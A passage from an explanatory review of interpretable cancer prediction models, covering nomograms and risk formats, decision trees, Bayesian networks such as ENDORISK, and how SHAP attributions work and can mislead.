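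Many published nomograms come without an equation. *Prediction Models for Postoperative Delirium Among Cancer Patients* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies, 22 of which used a nomogram, and found that many of the 32 left out the full equation, the intercept or the rules for coding each predictor. This omission is also common in leading journals. *TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020) looked at prediction models of all kinds in seven top general medical journals and found that only 42% of the relevant studies from 2016 and 2017 reported the full model.

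#### Other formats for the same result

A points score simplifies the sum further by rounding the coefficients to small whole numbers. In the oesophageal model, a squamous tumour and an early T-stage could count two points each, and grade 3 and female sex one each. A total of two points would then correspond to a chance between 30% and 32%, depending on which factors made up the total, so this rounding loses little precision.

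A web calculator needs no rounding and avoids errors in reading a chart. Halilaj and colleagues put 18 cancer models online as calculators, though they say doctors should use them for information and not for decision support. A calculator can run a random forest as easily as a regression, so a simple input form does not mean that anyone can interpret the model behind it.

The result can also be stated as a frequency: "Of 100 men with this type, grade and stage of tumour who have this treatment before surgery, about 32 will have no tumour left in the tissue removed." An icon array shows the same result as 100 small shapes, 32 of them coloured.

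### How researchers redesigned PREDICT

The first PREDICT website showed survival in a stacked bar chart, with a segment for each treatment on top of the segment for surgery alone. Farmer, Pearson and colleagues (2021), in *Redevelopment of the Predict*, asked 50 members of the public to enter a patient's details and report her chance of survival. For surgery alone, 92% answered correctly, compared with 58% for hormone therapy and 46% for hormone therapy plus chemotherapy. Those who were wrong had given the extra survival from the treatment instead of the total. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may have misread the question, but later research also found that people misinterpret the chart.

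The team also watched a hospital meeting where specialists decided on treatment, held a focus group with 18 clinicians and surveyed 75 more. The specialists at the meeting spent about three minutes on each patient, and they found PREDICT most useful when the expected benefit was between 3% and 5%, where small differences matter. They needed a display that was quick and precise. Some patients and members of the public found the site cold, and some feared a bad result or doubted that a percentage could apply to one person.

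Farmer and colleagues showed sketches to 11 clinicians, then recorded seven oncologists and 12 former breast cancer patients as they used a working prototype. The finished site can show the same result as a table, survival curves, a bar chart, text or an icon array. The table suits specialists comparing small differences, while the curves show patients how a benefit changes over time. Users can choose the time period. Percentages appear as whole numbers unless the user asks for decimals, and uncertainty ranges are hidden by default because feedback on them was mixed.

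Members of the public found human-shaped icons too upsetting, so the icon array now uses abstract shapes. The site also now shows the percentage of women who would survive if none died of breast cancer. If that figure is 70% and a patient's predicted survival is 60%, breast cancer treatment could add at most 10 percentage points, so a treatment that adds 5 achieves half of the possible benefit.

The design work was careful, but it is weaker evidence that people understand the new site better. Farmer and colleagues do not report asking users of the new version their three survival questions, and none of the patients who tested it was facing the treatment decision at the time. The bar chart is also still one of the five formats.

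### How doctors read probabilities

Most research on how doctors read probabilities concerns test results, where they have to combine several numbers. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a group where 1% have cancer. Many doctors conclude that a woman with a positive result probably has cancer. The answer is easier to see with natural frequencies, which are counts that keep the size of each group in view. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of the 98 women who test positive, about 9%, have cancer.

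Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians diagnostic problems of this kind, stated in percentages. On the prostate cancer problem, 80% answered wrongly, compared with 69% for breast cancer and 57% for bowel cancer. The physicians also rated their confidence, and on average their confident wrong answers outweighed their confident right ones. Such problems are much easier to solve when stated as natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved 7% of problems stated as probabilities and 45% of those stated as natural frequencies.

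The largest test with doctors was a randomised trial by Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), reported in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*. They told 874 doctors about a patient who had a 50% chance of having an invented disease before testing positive for it. The test detects 60% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people, so the correct probability after the positive result was 86%.

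| What the doctors saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Text only | 11.8% |
| Text and a nomogram | 25.8% |
| Text and a natural frequency tree | 35.3% |
| Text and a graph of probability before and after the test | 39.9% |

All three graphics helped, but most doctors still answered incorrectly. In the group that saw the frequency tree, 84% correctly identified the 300 patients who had the disease and tested positive. Far fewer then divided 300 by 350, the total number who tested positive. A display for busy clinicians should therefore print the final answer as well as the counts.

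These findings apply directly to a model that labels a scan "malignant", because the doctor needs to know how many patients with that label have cancer. They apply less well to a model that already returns a single probability. *Beyond Fracture Probability* recommends "X out of 100 people like you" over percentages for such risks too, but the evidence is less consistent. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, percentages were the clearest format, and the same risk seemed larger when written as "x out of 100". *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* accepts either format if it names the group and the time period. Evidence on icon arrays is also mixed. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites a survey in which Americans on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, understood bar graphs better than icon arrays.

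### What a clearer display cannot fix

In the trial by Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 65% of doctors who saw the probability graph chose to treat the patient, compared with 56% of those who saw only text. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the probability each doctor had worked out, which suggests that the graph changed decisions by changing what doctors thought the risk was. A clear display of a wrong risk would presumably change decisions in the same way, so if every doctor had read PREDICT 2.2 correctly, more of them would have acted on its inflated risks.

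A readable format does not explain an opaque model either. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A nomogram based on pretreatment CT radiomics features for predicting complete response*, made a chart for oesophageal cancer that includes a "Rad-score", a number calculated from patterns in the CT scan. A doctor can see how many points the score contributes but not what in the scan made it high. Such scores can also fail on new patients. *External validation of 18F-FDG PET-based radiomic models* retested published models that used PET rather than CT scans to find oesophageal cancer remaining after treatment. The original AUCs were above 0.77, but the best model's AUC was only 0.64 in 189 new patients, and its predicted risks were far too extreme.

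## Decision trees and Bayesian networks: models a doctor can read

A doctor can inspect a small decision tree or a Bayesian network directly, which isn't possible with a chart built around an opaque score. How much of the model the doctor can follow depends on its size and on whether the doctor wants to understand the whole model or one prediction.

### How a tree chooses its questions

An algorithm builds a tree from past patients by splitting them into two groups, then splitting each group again. At each step it looks for the question that leaves the groups least mixed. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, depends only on the share of patients who relapse, p:

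impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Gini impurity is the chance that two patients drawn at random from the group have different outcomes, if the same patient can be drawn twice. It is 0 when everyone has the same outcome and 0.5 when half the group relapses.

Take 100 invented patients, 40 of whom relapse, and split them by whether the cancer had reached their lymph nodes:

| Group | Patients | Relapses | Share | Impurity |
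|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.48 |
| Cancer in the lymph nodes | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.42 |
| No cancer in the lymph nodes | 60 | 12 | 20% | 0.32 |

Weighting the two groups by size gives an impurity of 0.4 × 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.36, down from 0.48 before the split. If a split at age 70 gave two groups of 50, with 22 and 18 relapses, the impurity would fall only to 0.477. The algorithm tests every available input, and every possible cut-off on measurements such as age, and picks the question that lowers the impurity most, which here is the one about lymph nodes.

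It then repeats the search inside each group until the groups are too small or further splits gain too little. Among the 40 patients with affected nodes, the best question might be whether the tumour has grown along nerves. Of the 20 patients with nerve invasion, 18 relapse, compared with 10 of the 20 without it. Among the other 60 patients, the best question might be about a blood test result.

A new patient has cancer in her lymph nodes but no nerve invasion. The first answer puts her in the group of 40 and the second in the group of 20 in which 10 relapsed, so her predicted risk is 50%. Her doctor can see that nerve invasion would have raised the prediction to 90%, and that the blood test did not affect it. The doctor can also see that the prediction is based on only 20 patients, so any risk from about 30% to 70% is plausible. Everyone in that group gets the same 50%, whether the cancer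 has reached one lymph node or ten.

### A tree for bladder cancer

The 2021 survey's example of a tree that doctors can easily interpret comes from *A precystectomy decision model to predict pathological upstaging and oncological outcomes* (Mitra, Skinner and colleagues, 2013). They reviewed 1,964 patients who had their bladders removed at the University of Southern California between 1971 and 2008. The tree covers 948 of them, who had received no chemotherapy before surgery and whose tumours appeared at that point to have grown into the bladder muscle but no further.

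In 512 of the 948 patients (54%), the pathologist who examined the removed bladder found a more advanced cancer than doctors had expected, which is called upstaging. Upstaged patients had more recurrences and shorter survival. Mitra and colleagues wanted to identify these patients in advance because they might gain the most from chemotherapy before surgery.

The tree's first question is whether the patient has hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine cannot drain. The second is whether the tumour has a papillary (finger-like) growth pattern. The third depends on the answer to the second:

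| Path through the tree | Share upstaged |
|---|---|
| Hydronephrosis | 70.6% |
| No hydronephrosis, non-papillary tumour, deep muscle invasion | 71.7% |
| No hydronephrosis, non-papillary tumour, no deep muscle invasion | 53.8% |
| No hydronephrosis, mixed tumour, over 65 | 47% |
| No hydronephrosis, mixed tumour, 65 or under | 33% |

For a 70-year-old with a mixed tumour and no hydronephrosis, the path ends at 47%. In this tree, age matters only for mixed tumours, and deep muscle invasion matters only for non-papillary ones. A simple points score could not represent this, because it would add the same points for age whatever the growth pattern.

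Mitra and colleagues also used cross-validation, repeatedly building a model on part of their data and testing it on the rest. The resulting tree divided patients into three risk groups with significantly different survival. Patients with hydronephrosis had the worst outcomes.

The lower branches are less reliable than the first. The difference between older and younger patients with mixed tumours was only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.036). The algorithm also chose to split these patients by age because doing so separated them well, so testing the difference on the same patients makes it look more reliable than it is. Since no one in the data had chemotherapy before surgery, the tree can identify patients with a high risk of upstaging but not those whom chemotherapy would help.

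Researchers still build single trees for this disease. *Risk stratification and conditional recurrence after radical cystectomy* used data on 3,196 patients treated at 16 European centres between 1990 and 2024. Its tree sorts patients into low and high risk of recurrence after bladder removal, using features such as how far the tumour had grown and whether it had reached lymph nodes. The two groups get different follow-up schedules. Trees can also be built from very little data. *Clinical risk stratification in patients with surgically resectable micropapillary bladder cancer* used one to divide 103 patients with a rare form of the disease into three survival groups.

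### Where trees stop being readable

Small samples are a particular problem because a slight change in the data can produce a different tree. In the invented example, suppose that tumour grade was the second-best choice for the first question, with 27 relapses among the 40 patients with high-grade tumours and 13 among the other 60. Its impurity is 0.379, slightly higher than the 0.36 for lymph nodes. Now suppose that four patients had different lymph node results, so that two who relapsed moved to the unaffected group and two who did not relapse moved to the affected group. The lymph node split would then have 26 relapses in the affected group and 14 in the unaffected group. Its impurity would rise to 0.397, and the algorithm would start with grade instead.

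Every question further down could change as well. Two hospitals with similar patients could publish trees that seem to explain the disease differently, even if the trees give most patients similar risks. A doctor should not read much into the order of the questions unless the same order appears in other data.

Size also limits how readable a tree is. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 final groups. A doctor could still understand a single prediction by following one patient through the ten questions, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind. Lu and colleagues note that complex tasks with many inputs can produce trees with hundreds of branches.

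Random forests reduce this instability but are no longer readable. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the patients and considers a random selection of inputs at each split, so averaging the trees' predictions cancels out much of the chance variation between them. But with 500 trees, each ten questions deep, one prediction can depend on 5,000 answers. Lu and colleagues point out that a person could draw every tree in the forest and still not know which features drive its decisions.

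*Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) argues that medical models should be interpretable by their structure, and includes shallow trees among the options. It also warns about a common shortcut for forests, ranking inputs by how much they reduce the Gini impurity across all the trees. This ranking can mislead when inputs are correlated. For example, if two blood tests measure nearly the same thing, the ranking splits the importance between them, and both may look unimportant.

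Keeping a tree small also has drawbacks, as a staging system for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, shows. Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*, applied a simplified version to 812 patients in Helsinki. It works like a small decision tree written by hand by experts. Patients with low beta-2 microglobulin, high albumin and normal lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) are in stage 1. Those with very high beta-2 microglobulin and high LDH are in stage 3, and everyone else is in stage 2.

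Anyone can apply these rules, but they place 595 of the 812 patients in stage 2, where 55% died within five years, close to the 51% for all patients. For most patients, then, knowing the stage added almost nothing to knowing the average. The other two stages were more informative, with death rates of 16% and 70%.

Rachidi and colleagues then tried to make a neural network interpretable by penalising it during training whenever its predictions strayed from those of a logistic regression with only two inputs, age and LDH. They call the resulting networks "interpretable by design", but they had to use SHAP, a post hoc method, to see which inputs the networks relied on. Under the definitions used here, these networks are still opaque. The logistic regression was readable and did as well as a network trained without the penalty, classifying 85 of 122 test patients correctly against the network's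 84.

### How a Bayesian network updates a risk

A decision tree has a fixed order of questions, so a missing test result can prevent it from producing a prediction unless its builders supplied a substitute question. A Bayesian network can use whatever findings are available, in any order.

Each node in the network is a variable, such as whether a cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. An arrow joins two nodes when the probabilities of one depend directly on the value of the other. Each node also has a table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. An invented network might have three nodes, with arrows from "spread" to a blood marker and to a scan:

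| Node | Probability |
|---|---|
| Spread to the lymph nodes | 20% |
| Raised marker | 70% with spread, 10% without |
| Suspicious scan | 80% with spread, 20% without |

Before any tests, the risk that a patient's cancer has spread is 20%. Of 1,000 such patients, 200 have cancer that has spread, and 140 of them have a raised marker. Among the other 800, 80 have a raised marker. In total, 220 patients have a raised marker, and the cancer has spread in 140 of them. If the patient's marker is raised, her risk is therefore about 64%.

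Then her scan comes back suspicious. Scans are suspicious for 112 of the 140 patients with spread and a raised marker (80%), and for 16 of the 80 with a raised marker but no spread (20%). Her risk is therefore 112 out of 128, or 87.5%. If the marker result had been missing, the network would have used the scan alone. Scans are suspicious for 160 patients with spread and 160 without it, so her risk would have been 50%.

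The second step applies the scan's usual rates, 80% and 20%, to patients who all have a raised marker. This is correct only if the two tests are independent both among patients with spread and among patients without it. The graph represents this assumption by having no arrow between marker and scan.

It could easily be wrong, because inflammation might raise the marker and also enlarge the lymph nodes, making the scan look suspicious. If 40 of the 80 patients with a raised marker but no spread had a suspicious scan, instead of 16, the risk would be 112 out of 152, or 74%. The network's builders could correct this by adding an arrow between the tests or a node for inflammation. A doctor who knows about the inflammation can spot the problem by looking at the graph, which is an advantage over a model with no visible structure.

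### Networks for bowel and endometrial cancer

Banegas-Luna and colleagues describe a Bayesian network that predicts whether bowel cancer will return, based on data from ACTUR, a US military cancer registry. They report a "positive prediction rate" of 78% to 84%. This may mean that about four in five patients whom the network flagged went on to relapse, which would not show how many relapses it missed. The rate was also measured on the training data, and models usually perform better on such data than on new patients. Banegas-Luna and colleagues add that the registry's data may be unreliable and inconsistent, because some of the contributing institutions had no approved cancer programme. They do not describe the network's variables or arrows, so readers cannot judge from their account whether a doctor could read it.

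ENDORISK, a network for cancer of the womb lining (endometrial cancer), has much better documentation. *Preoperative risk stratification in endometrial cancer (ENDORISK) by a Bayesian network model* (Reijnen, Gogou and colleagues, 2020) describes the network, which is designed to estimate before surgery whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes and whether the patient will survive the disease for five years. The first estimate can help a surgeon decide whether to remove lymph nodes. Removing the nodes routinely in early disease does not improve survival and causes complications in 15% to 20% of patients, but women whose cancer has spread need further treatment.

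#### How the team built ENDORISK

The team used records of 763 patients from ten European hospitals. Experts first drew a network that followed the natural course of the disease, from tumour growth to spread. Algorithms then searched for arrows that fitted the data and repeated the search on 500 random resamples. The team considered an arrow from this search only if its strength, which depended on how often it appeared across the resamples, was above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a sensible check against the instability that affects single trees.

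ENDORISK has nine inputs. Five come from a biopsy: the tumour's grade and the results of tests for four proteins. The other four are the blood marker CA-125, the platelet count, whether a scan shows enlarged lymph nodes, and whether a cervical smear shows abnormal cells. The network also includes findings that doctors learn only after surgery, such as whether the cancer has entered blood or lymph vessels. It estimates these along with the risk of spread.

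Reijnen and colleagues give the example of a patient with a grade 2 biopsy, abnormal cells in the smear, raised CA-125, and a positive test for L1CAM, one of the four proteins:

| Estimate | Before any findings | After the four findings |
|---|---|---|
| Spread to the lymph nodes | 8.6% | 77.7% |
| Grade 3 tumour in the removed womb | 18.7% | 73.9% |
| Cancer in blood or lymph vessels | 16.4% | 71.6% |

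The middle row is useful to a doctor because the network gives a 74% chance that the pathologist will find a grade 3 tumour after surgery, although the biopsy showed grade 2. A gynaecologist who doubts this can ask for a second look at the biopsy. A doctor who got only the 77.7% from a random forest would not see that the biopsy might be misleading.

#### How well it works

Reijnen and colleagues tested the network on 446 Norwegian patients, all of whom had had lymph nodes removed, and on 384 Dutch patients. The AUC was 0.82 for lymph node spread in the Norwegian group, and 0.82 and 0.84 for survival in the two groups. The Norwegian results also allow a rough check of calibration:

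| Predicted risk of spread | Patients | Patients with spread |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 24 | 0 |
| 1% to 5% | 225 | 4 (1.8%) |
| 6% to 15% | 84 | 14 (17%) |
| 16% to 25% | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| Over 25% | 70 | 25 (36%) |

The low predictions are well supported. Very high ones, such as 77.7%, have far less evidence behind them because the top group covers everything above 25% and has only 70 patients. Many results were also missing, including CA-125 for 88% of the Norwegian patients and scans for 72%. The network handled the missing data, but the test therefore provides little evidence of how much those inputs contribute.

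Reijnen and colleagues report a "false-negative rate" of 1.6% at a threshold of 5%, because the cancer had spread in 4 of the 249 patients below it. The term usually means the share of patients with spread whom a test misses, which here is 4 of 52, or 7.7%. Lombaers, Vrede and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a Personalized Risk Model for Lymph Node Metastasis*, cite the same study for the claim that a 10% threshold would miss only 4.3% of patients with spread. That cannot be right, because the 5% threshold already missed 7.7% and raising the threshold cannot reduce the number missed. The 4.3% is probably the share of patients below the 10% threshold whose cancer had spread.

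Two further tests followed in 2022. Vinklerová, Ovesná and colleagues (2022), in *External validation study of endometrial cancer preoperative risk stratification model (ENDORISK)*, tested the network on patients in Brno, Czech Republic. The AUC was 0.84 for spread and 0.86 for survival. They reported excellent calibration for grade 1 and 2 tumours but said the network needs more training for high-risk and advanced cancers. Grube, Reijnen and colleagues (2022), in *Improved preoperative risk stratification in endometrial carcinoma patients*, tested it in Tübingen, Germany. Across the validation groups, Lombaers and colleagues put the AUC for spread at 0.81, compared with 0.62 for tumour grade alone. ENDORISK's developers co-wrote both 2022 papers, so a fully independent test would still be valuable.

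A readable graph does not guarantee results this good. *Analysis of survival-related factors in patients with endometrial cancer* tested a different Bayesian network on 104 patients and found an AUC of 0.849. But of the 57 patients the network predicted would die, 33 survived.

#### The current version and the clinical trial

Doctors now sort endometrial cancers by genetic type, which the first version of ENDORISK covered only in part. In a 2025 update, *ENDORISK-2*, Lombaers, Reijnen and colleagues added two genetic markers and an ultrasound or MRI estimate of how deeply the tumour has grown into the womb's muscle. They tested the updated model on 581 patients in Brno and 247 in Tübingen.

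No one yet knows whether the network improves care. *Individualised endometrial cancer risk stratification by Bayesian prediction model ENDORISK*, an entry on the clinical-trial listing site Decentrialz, gives a start date of October 23, 2025 for a trial with a planned 735 patients. The trial is due to end in October 2032, so full results are unlikely before then.

### Arrows, tables and hidden steps

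Reijnen and colleagues write that the arrow from muscle invasion to lymph node spread can be read as "causes". That makes biological sense, but the data alone could not have shown it. In the invented network, the arrow runs from spread to marker. If it were reversed, the two nodes would give exactly the same probabilities as long as the tables were changed to match. The new tables would show that 22% of patients have a raised marker, and that spread is present in 64% of those patients and 7.7% of the others. A good fit to the data therefore cannot show which direction is right. But a doctor who took the reversed arrow as causal would conclude that lowering the marker prevents the cancer from spreading. The direction has to come from medical knowledge, as it partly did in ENDORISK, or from experiments.

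The tables are harder to inspect than the arrows. A node with two yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs a table with four rows, and a node with ten needs 1,024. Each row needs enough patients to support its probabilities, and only 53 of the 763 patients used to build ENDORISK were known to have lymph node spread. Builders must therefore limit the number of arrows. A missing arrow may mean that two variables are unrelated, or only that the data were too sparse to show a link.

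Builders also keep tables small by turning measurements into categories. ENDORISK records only whether CA-125 is below 35, so it treats levels of 36 and 360 the same.

A Bayesian network's inferences can be surprising even when its graph is simple and its tables are small. Suppose that the cancer has spread in 20% of patients, that 20% have an unrelated inflammation, and that a marker is raised in everyone who has either condition and in nobody else. The marker is raised in 36% of patients, and a raised marker increases the probability of spread from 20% to 56%. If the doctor then learns that the patient has the inflammation, the probability drops back to 20%, because the inflammation fully explains the raised marker. No arrow joins inflammation and spread in this graph, but learning about the inflammation changes the probability of spread by 36 percentage points. In a network with a dozen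 or more nodes, several such effects can happen at once.

How much each finding contributed is also hard to say, because it depends on which finding is considered first. In the first invented network, the marker raised the risk from 20% to 64% and the scan then raised it to 87.5%, so the marker seems to account for 44 points and the scan for 24. If the scan comes first, it raises the risk from 20% to 50%, and the marker adds only 37.5 points. Odds avoid this problem because each finding multiplies them by the same amount in either order. The odds of spread start at 1 to 4. A raised marker is seven times as common in patients with spread as in those without, and a suspicious scan four times as common, so the odds become 1/4 × 7 × 4 = 7, or 7 to 1. But odds are less familiar than percentages, and this multiplication works only when the findings are independent in the way described above.

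### Whether doctors understand these models

There is little evidence on whether doctors can use a decision tree or Bayesian network to explain or anticipate a prediction. Claims that doctors can read these models are usually based on how the models look. For example, Mitra and colleagues call their tree "visually intuitive", and Reijnen and colleagues write that their network resembles clinical reasoning.

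In the trial by Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, most doctors could not work out the chance of disease after a positive test, even with a graphic to help. That problem amounts to a Bayesian network with only two nodes. ENDORISK's software does the arithmetic for the doctor, but the trial suggests that most doctors could not check a result from the tables, even in a network that small.

Between 2019 and 2022, Lombaers and colleagues held eight focus groups on ENDORISK in the Netherlands with 41 health professionals, most of them gynaecologists. Participants saw a short presentation of the model and generally thought it would help them counsel patients. They also expected the model and its percentages to be hard to explain to patients, and most wanted training that covered how it calculates a risk. Their suggestions for the display included showing how much each finding had influenced the result.

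The network was supposed to be easy to read, and its graph does show which variables are connected, but these professionals wanted to know what had driven an individual patient's risk. The focus groups collected opinions and did not test understanding. The initiator of the ENDORISK project attended the first set of groups, which may have made some participants less critical.

The developers have also worked on the software's interface. Lombaers and Kleinau wrote instructions for a user test in which participants follow a tutorial, calculate the risk for invented patients and look at the explanation of the result. The stated purpose is to find parts of the interface that need changing. A test like this can show whether doctors can operate the software, but they could do so without understanding the network.

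Other researchers have tried to explain the inference as well as the graph, which suggests that the graph alone is not enough. *Explaining Bayesian networks a use case in endometrial cancer* (2024) cites two such efforts. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) proposed an incremental explanation of how a network reaches its conclusion, to increase clinicians' trust in it. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2022) studied how well users of Bayesian networks understand different explanation methods.

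Each path down a tree amounts to a rule of the form "if the patient has this and this, the risk is that", and written rules like these have been tested more directly. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer, using 301 rules that an algorithm had extracted from a group of neural networks. Thirty people, including AI specialists, health professionals and caregivers, saw predictions for four patients in three formats: the raw rules that applied to the patient, a radar chart of the contributing factors, and a ranked list of the same factors.

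Participants rated the raw rules as significantly less interpretable and less useful than the chart or the list, which scored about the same. The AI specialists' ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other participants. Umbrico and colleagues did not record how many participants were doctors. They measured how interpretable the formats seemed to participants, but did not test whether participants understood them correctly.

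The preferred formats also leave out information that the rules contain. A factor's weight depends on how often it appears in the rules that apply to the patient, and does not show whether the factor raises or lowers the risk. In one example, the patient's predicted risk is 27%, and the list gives "never smoker" a weight of 77%. A reader could easily conclude that never having smoked raised her risk.

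## Explanations added after training: feature scores and written reasons

In the invented Bayesian network for lymph node spread, the credit each finding received depended on which one the doctor considered first. The same problem arises in any model whose inputs interact. The usual solution is to average each input's credit over every possible order, which is the idea behind SHAP. Wei and colleagues applied SHAP to their random forest, and it is by far the most widely adopted attribution technique in oncology, according to *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*.

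### How Shapley values divide the credit

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) compares a patient's predicted risk with a baseline, which is the model's average prediction for a comparison group. It divides the difference among the model's inputs, using a method Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for fairly sharing a payout among players who had earned it together.

Suppose the baseline is 20%. If the model knows only finding A, it predicts 30%, and if it knows only finding B, it predicts 25%. With both, it predicts 50%. The two findings can enter in two orders:

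| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 (from 20% to 30%) | 20 (from 30% to 50%) |
| B, then A | 25 (from 25% to 50%) | 5 (from 20% to 25%) |
| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

A gets 17.5 points and B gets 12.5, which add up to the 30-point difference between the baseline and the prediction. In the Bayesian network, the same calculation gives about 41 points to the marker and 27 to the scan.

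For a model with p inputs, Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, give the Shapley value of input i as:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that does not include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and Σ sums the results over every such set. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction given only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change from adding i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs this share is always one half, so A's score is ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (50 − 25) = 17.5.

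Most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP therefore fills each gap with values from patients in the comparison group and averages the resulting predictions. The number of sets grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 16 inputs, like the one by Wei and colleagues, has 32,768 sets for each input. Ladbury, Zarinshenas and colleagues (2022) note in *Utilization of model-agnostic explainable artificial intelligence frameworks in oncology* that a shortcut for tree-based models gives exact values with little computation. For other models, the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

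### What a SHAP chart tells a doctor

A SHAP chart for one patient has a bar for each input, and together the bars show how the inputs moved the prediction from the baseline to the patient's predicted risk. A doctor can see which inputs moved it most, and in which direction. If the longest bar is for a blood value that was raised that week because of an infection, the doctor has a good reason to discount the prediction.

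Charts that combine many patients can also reveal patterns that a simple regression would miss. Ladbury and colleagues describe a prostate cancer model in which the share of biopsy samples containing cancer hardly mattered unless the tumour had a Gleason score (a grade of how aggressive it looks) of 8 or more. In those tumours, a cut-off of 70% of samples separated outcomes better than the 50% used in practice. The researchers found the cut-off by looking at a plot, so it is a hypothesis to test on other patients.

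The length of a bar is easy to misread. In the worked example, A's bar is 17.5 points long, but removing A would lower the prediction by 25 points, from 50% to 25%. On its own, A adds 10 points and B adds 5, and another 15 appear only when both are present. SHAP splits those 15 points equally between A and B, and an ordinary bar chart does not show that they come from the combination. Some charts also use log-odds instead of percentage points. On that scale, A's bar would be 0.82 and B's 0.57, and few doctors could convert either into a change in risk.

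#### The model, not the disease

Like other explanations of predictive models, SHAP bars describe associations, not causes. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, a patient's current medications have a bar of −1 percentage point, but this doesn't show that the medications lower the risk.

Published interpretations of SHAP scores often go beyond what the scores show. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (Yadav and Gupta, 2026) describes a model that predicts whether melanoma will respond to immunotherapy. SHAP identified features of the immune environment around the tumour, along with measures of mutation, as key drivers of the model's predictions. Yadav and Gupta write that this helps connect the model's outputs to "actionable biology". But SHAP shows only that the model relied on these features. Finding out whether changing them would change a patient's response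 requires an experiment.

#### Compared with whom?

The bars also depend on the comparison group. In the first section's example, the patient with stage III colon cancer had a predicted risk of 37%, against an average of 31%. If everyone in the comparison group has stage III cancer, the bars add up to 6 points and her stage gets no credit, because it does not distinguish her from the others. If the group includes earlier stages and has an average risk of 20%, the bars add up to 17 points, and her stage may have the longest one. The model and the patient are the same in both cases, so a chart is incomplete unless it names its comparison group. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of comparison data as part of what SHAP calculates.

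Training can make the comparison artificial. Rai and colleagues used British general practice records in which about 0.6% of people had lung cancer. Because models learn rare outcomes poorly, researchers often train them on equal numbers of people with and without a disease. The average prediction is then close to 50%, so a patient's bars show how she differs from an imaginary population in which half the people have lung cancer. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training inflates the predicted risks.

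### Inputs that measure nearly the same thing

Fibrinogen and C-reactive protein are blood proteins that rise with inflammation. Suppose they always rise together. One model might use only fibrinogen, and SHAP might give it 20 points. Another might use both equally, and SHAP would give each 10. The two models would make the same predictions, but if age gets 15 points in both, fibrinogen would rank first in one model's SHAP chart and age would rank first in the other's. Each chart is right about its own model, but a doctor who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion about which factor matters.

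SHAP can also fill in missing inputs with values that don't fit the patient's other values. When it combines a patient's high fibrinogen with someone else's normal C-reactive protein, the result is unlike any patient in the training data. The model's prediction for that combination may be nonsense, but SHAP still includes it in the average.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, tested how correlated inputs affect feature rankings in a public dataset of 569 breast masses, each with 30 measurements of its cell nuclei. They trained 50 gradient boosting models that differed only in random choices and ranked the inputs by their average SHAP values. Two measurements of the largest nuclei, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98. Their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance.

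Part of this instability came from testing each model on different patients. Across all 435 pairs of inputs, 37% changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, but this fell to 23% when Caraker and colleagues kept the test patients the same. Neural networks were much less stable, with 87% of pairs changing order that often. Most of that instability came from retraining the network rather than from sampling error in SHAP. When the researchers ran SHAP 20 times on one fixed network, only 11% of pairs were unstable, and a larger comparison group cut this to 4%.

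Caraker and colleagues also proved that this problem has no complete solution. If equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can match every model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair. They recommend averaging SHAP values over many models and reporting ties. Averaging helped less on the breast data than in their simulations. Averages of 25 models still disagreed about how to rank perimeter and area in 30% of comparisons. The disagreement vanished with averages of 50 models, but there were only 50 models, so these averages were presumably all the same.

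A simpler remedy is to combine perimeter and area into one bar for nucleus size. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends grouping highly correlated inputs this way and reporting a range around each SHAP value.

#### When equally good models give different reasons

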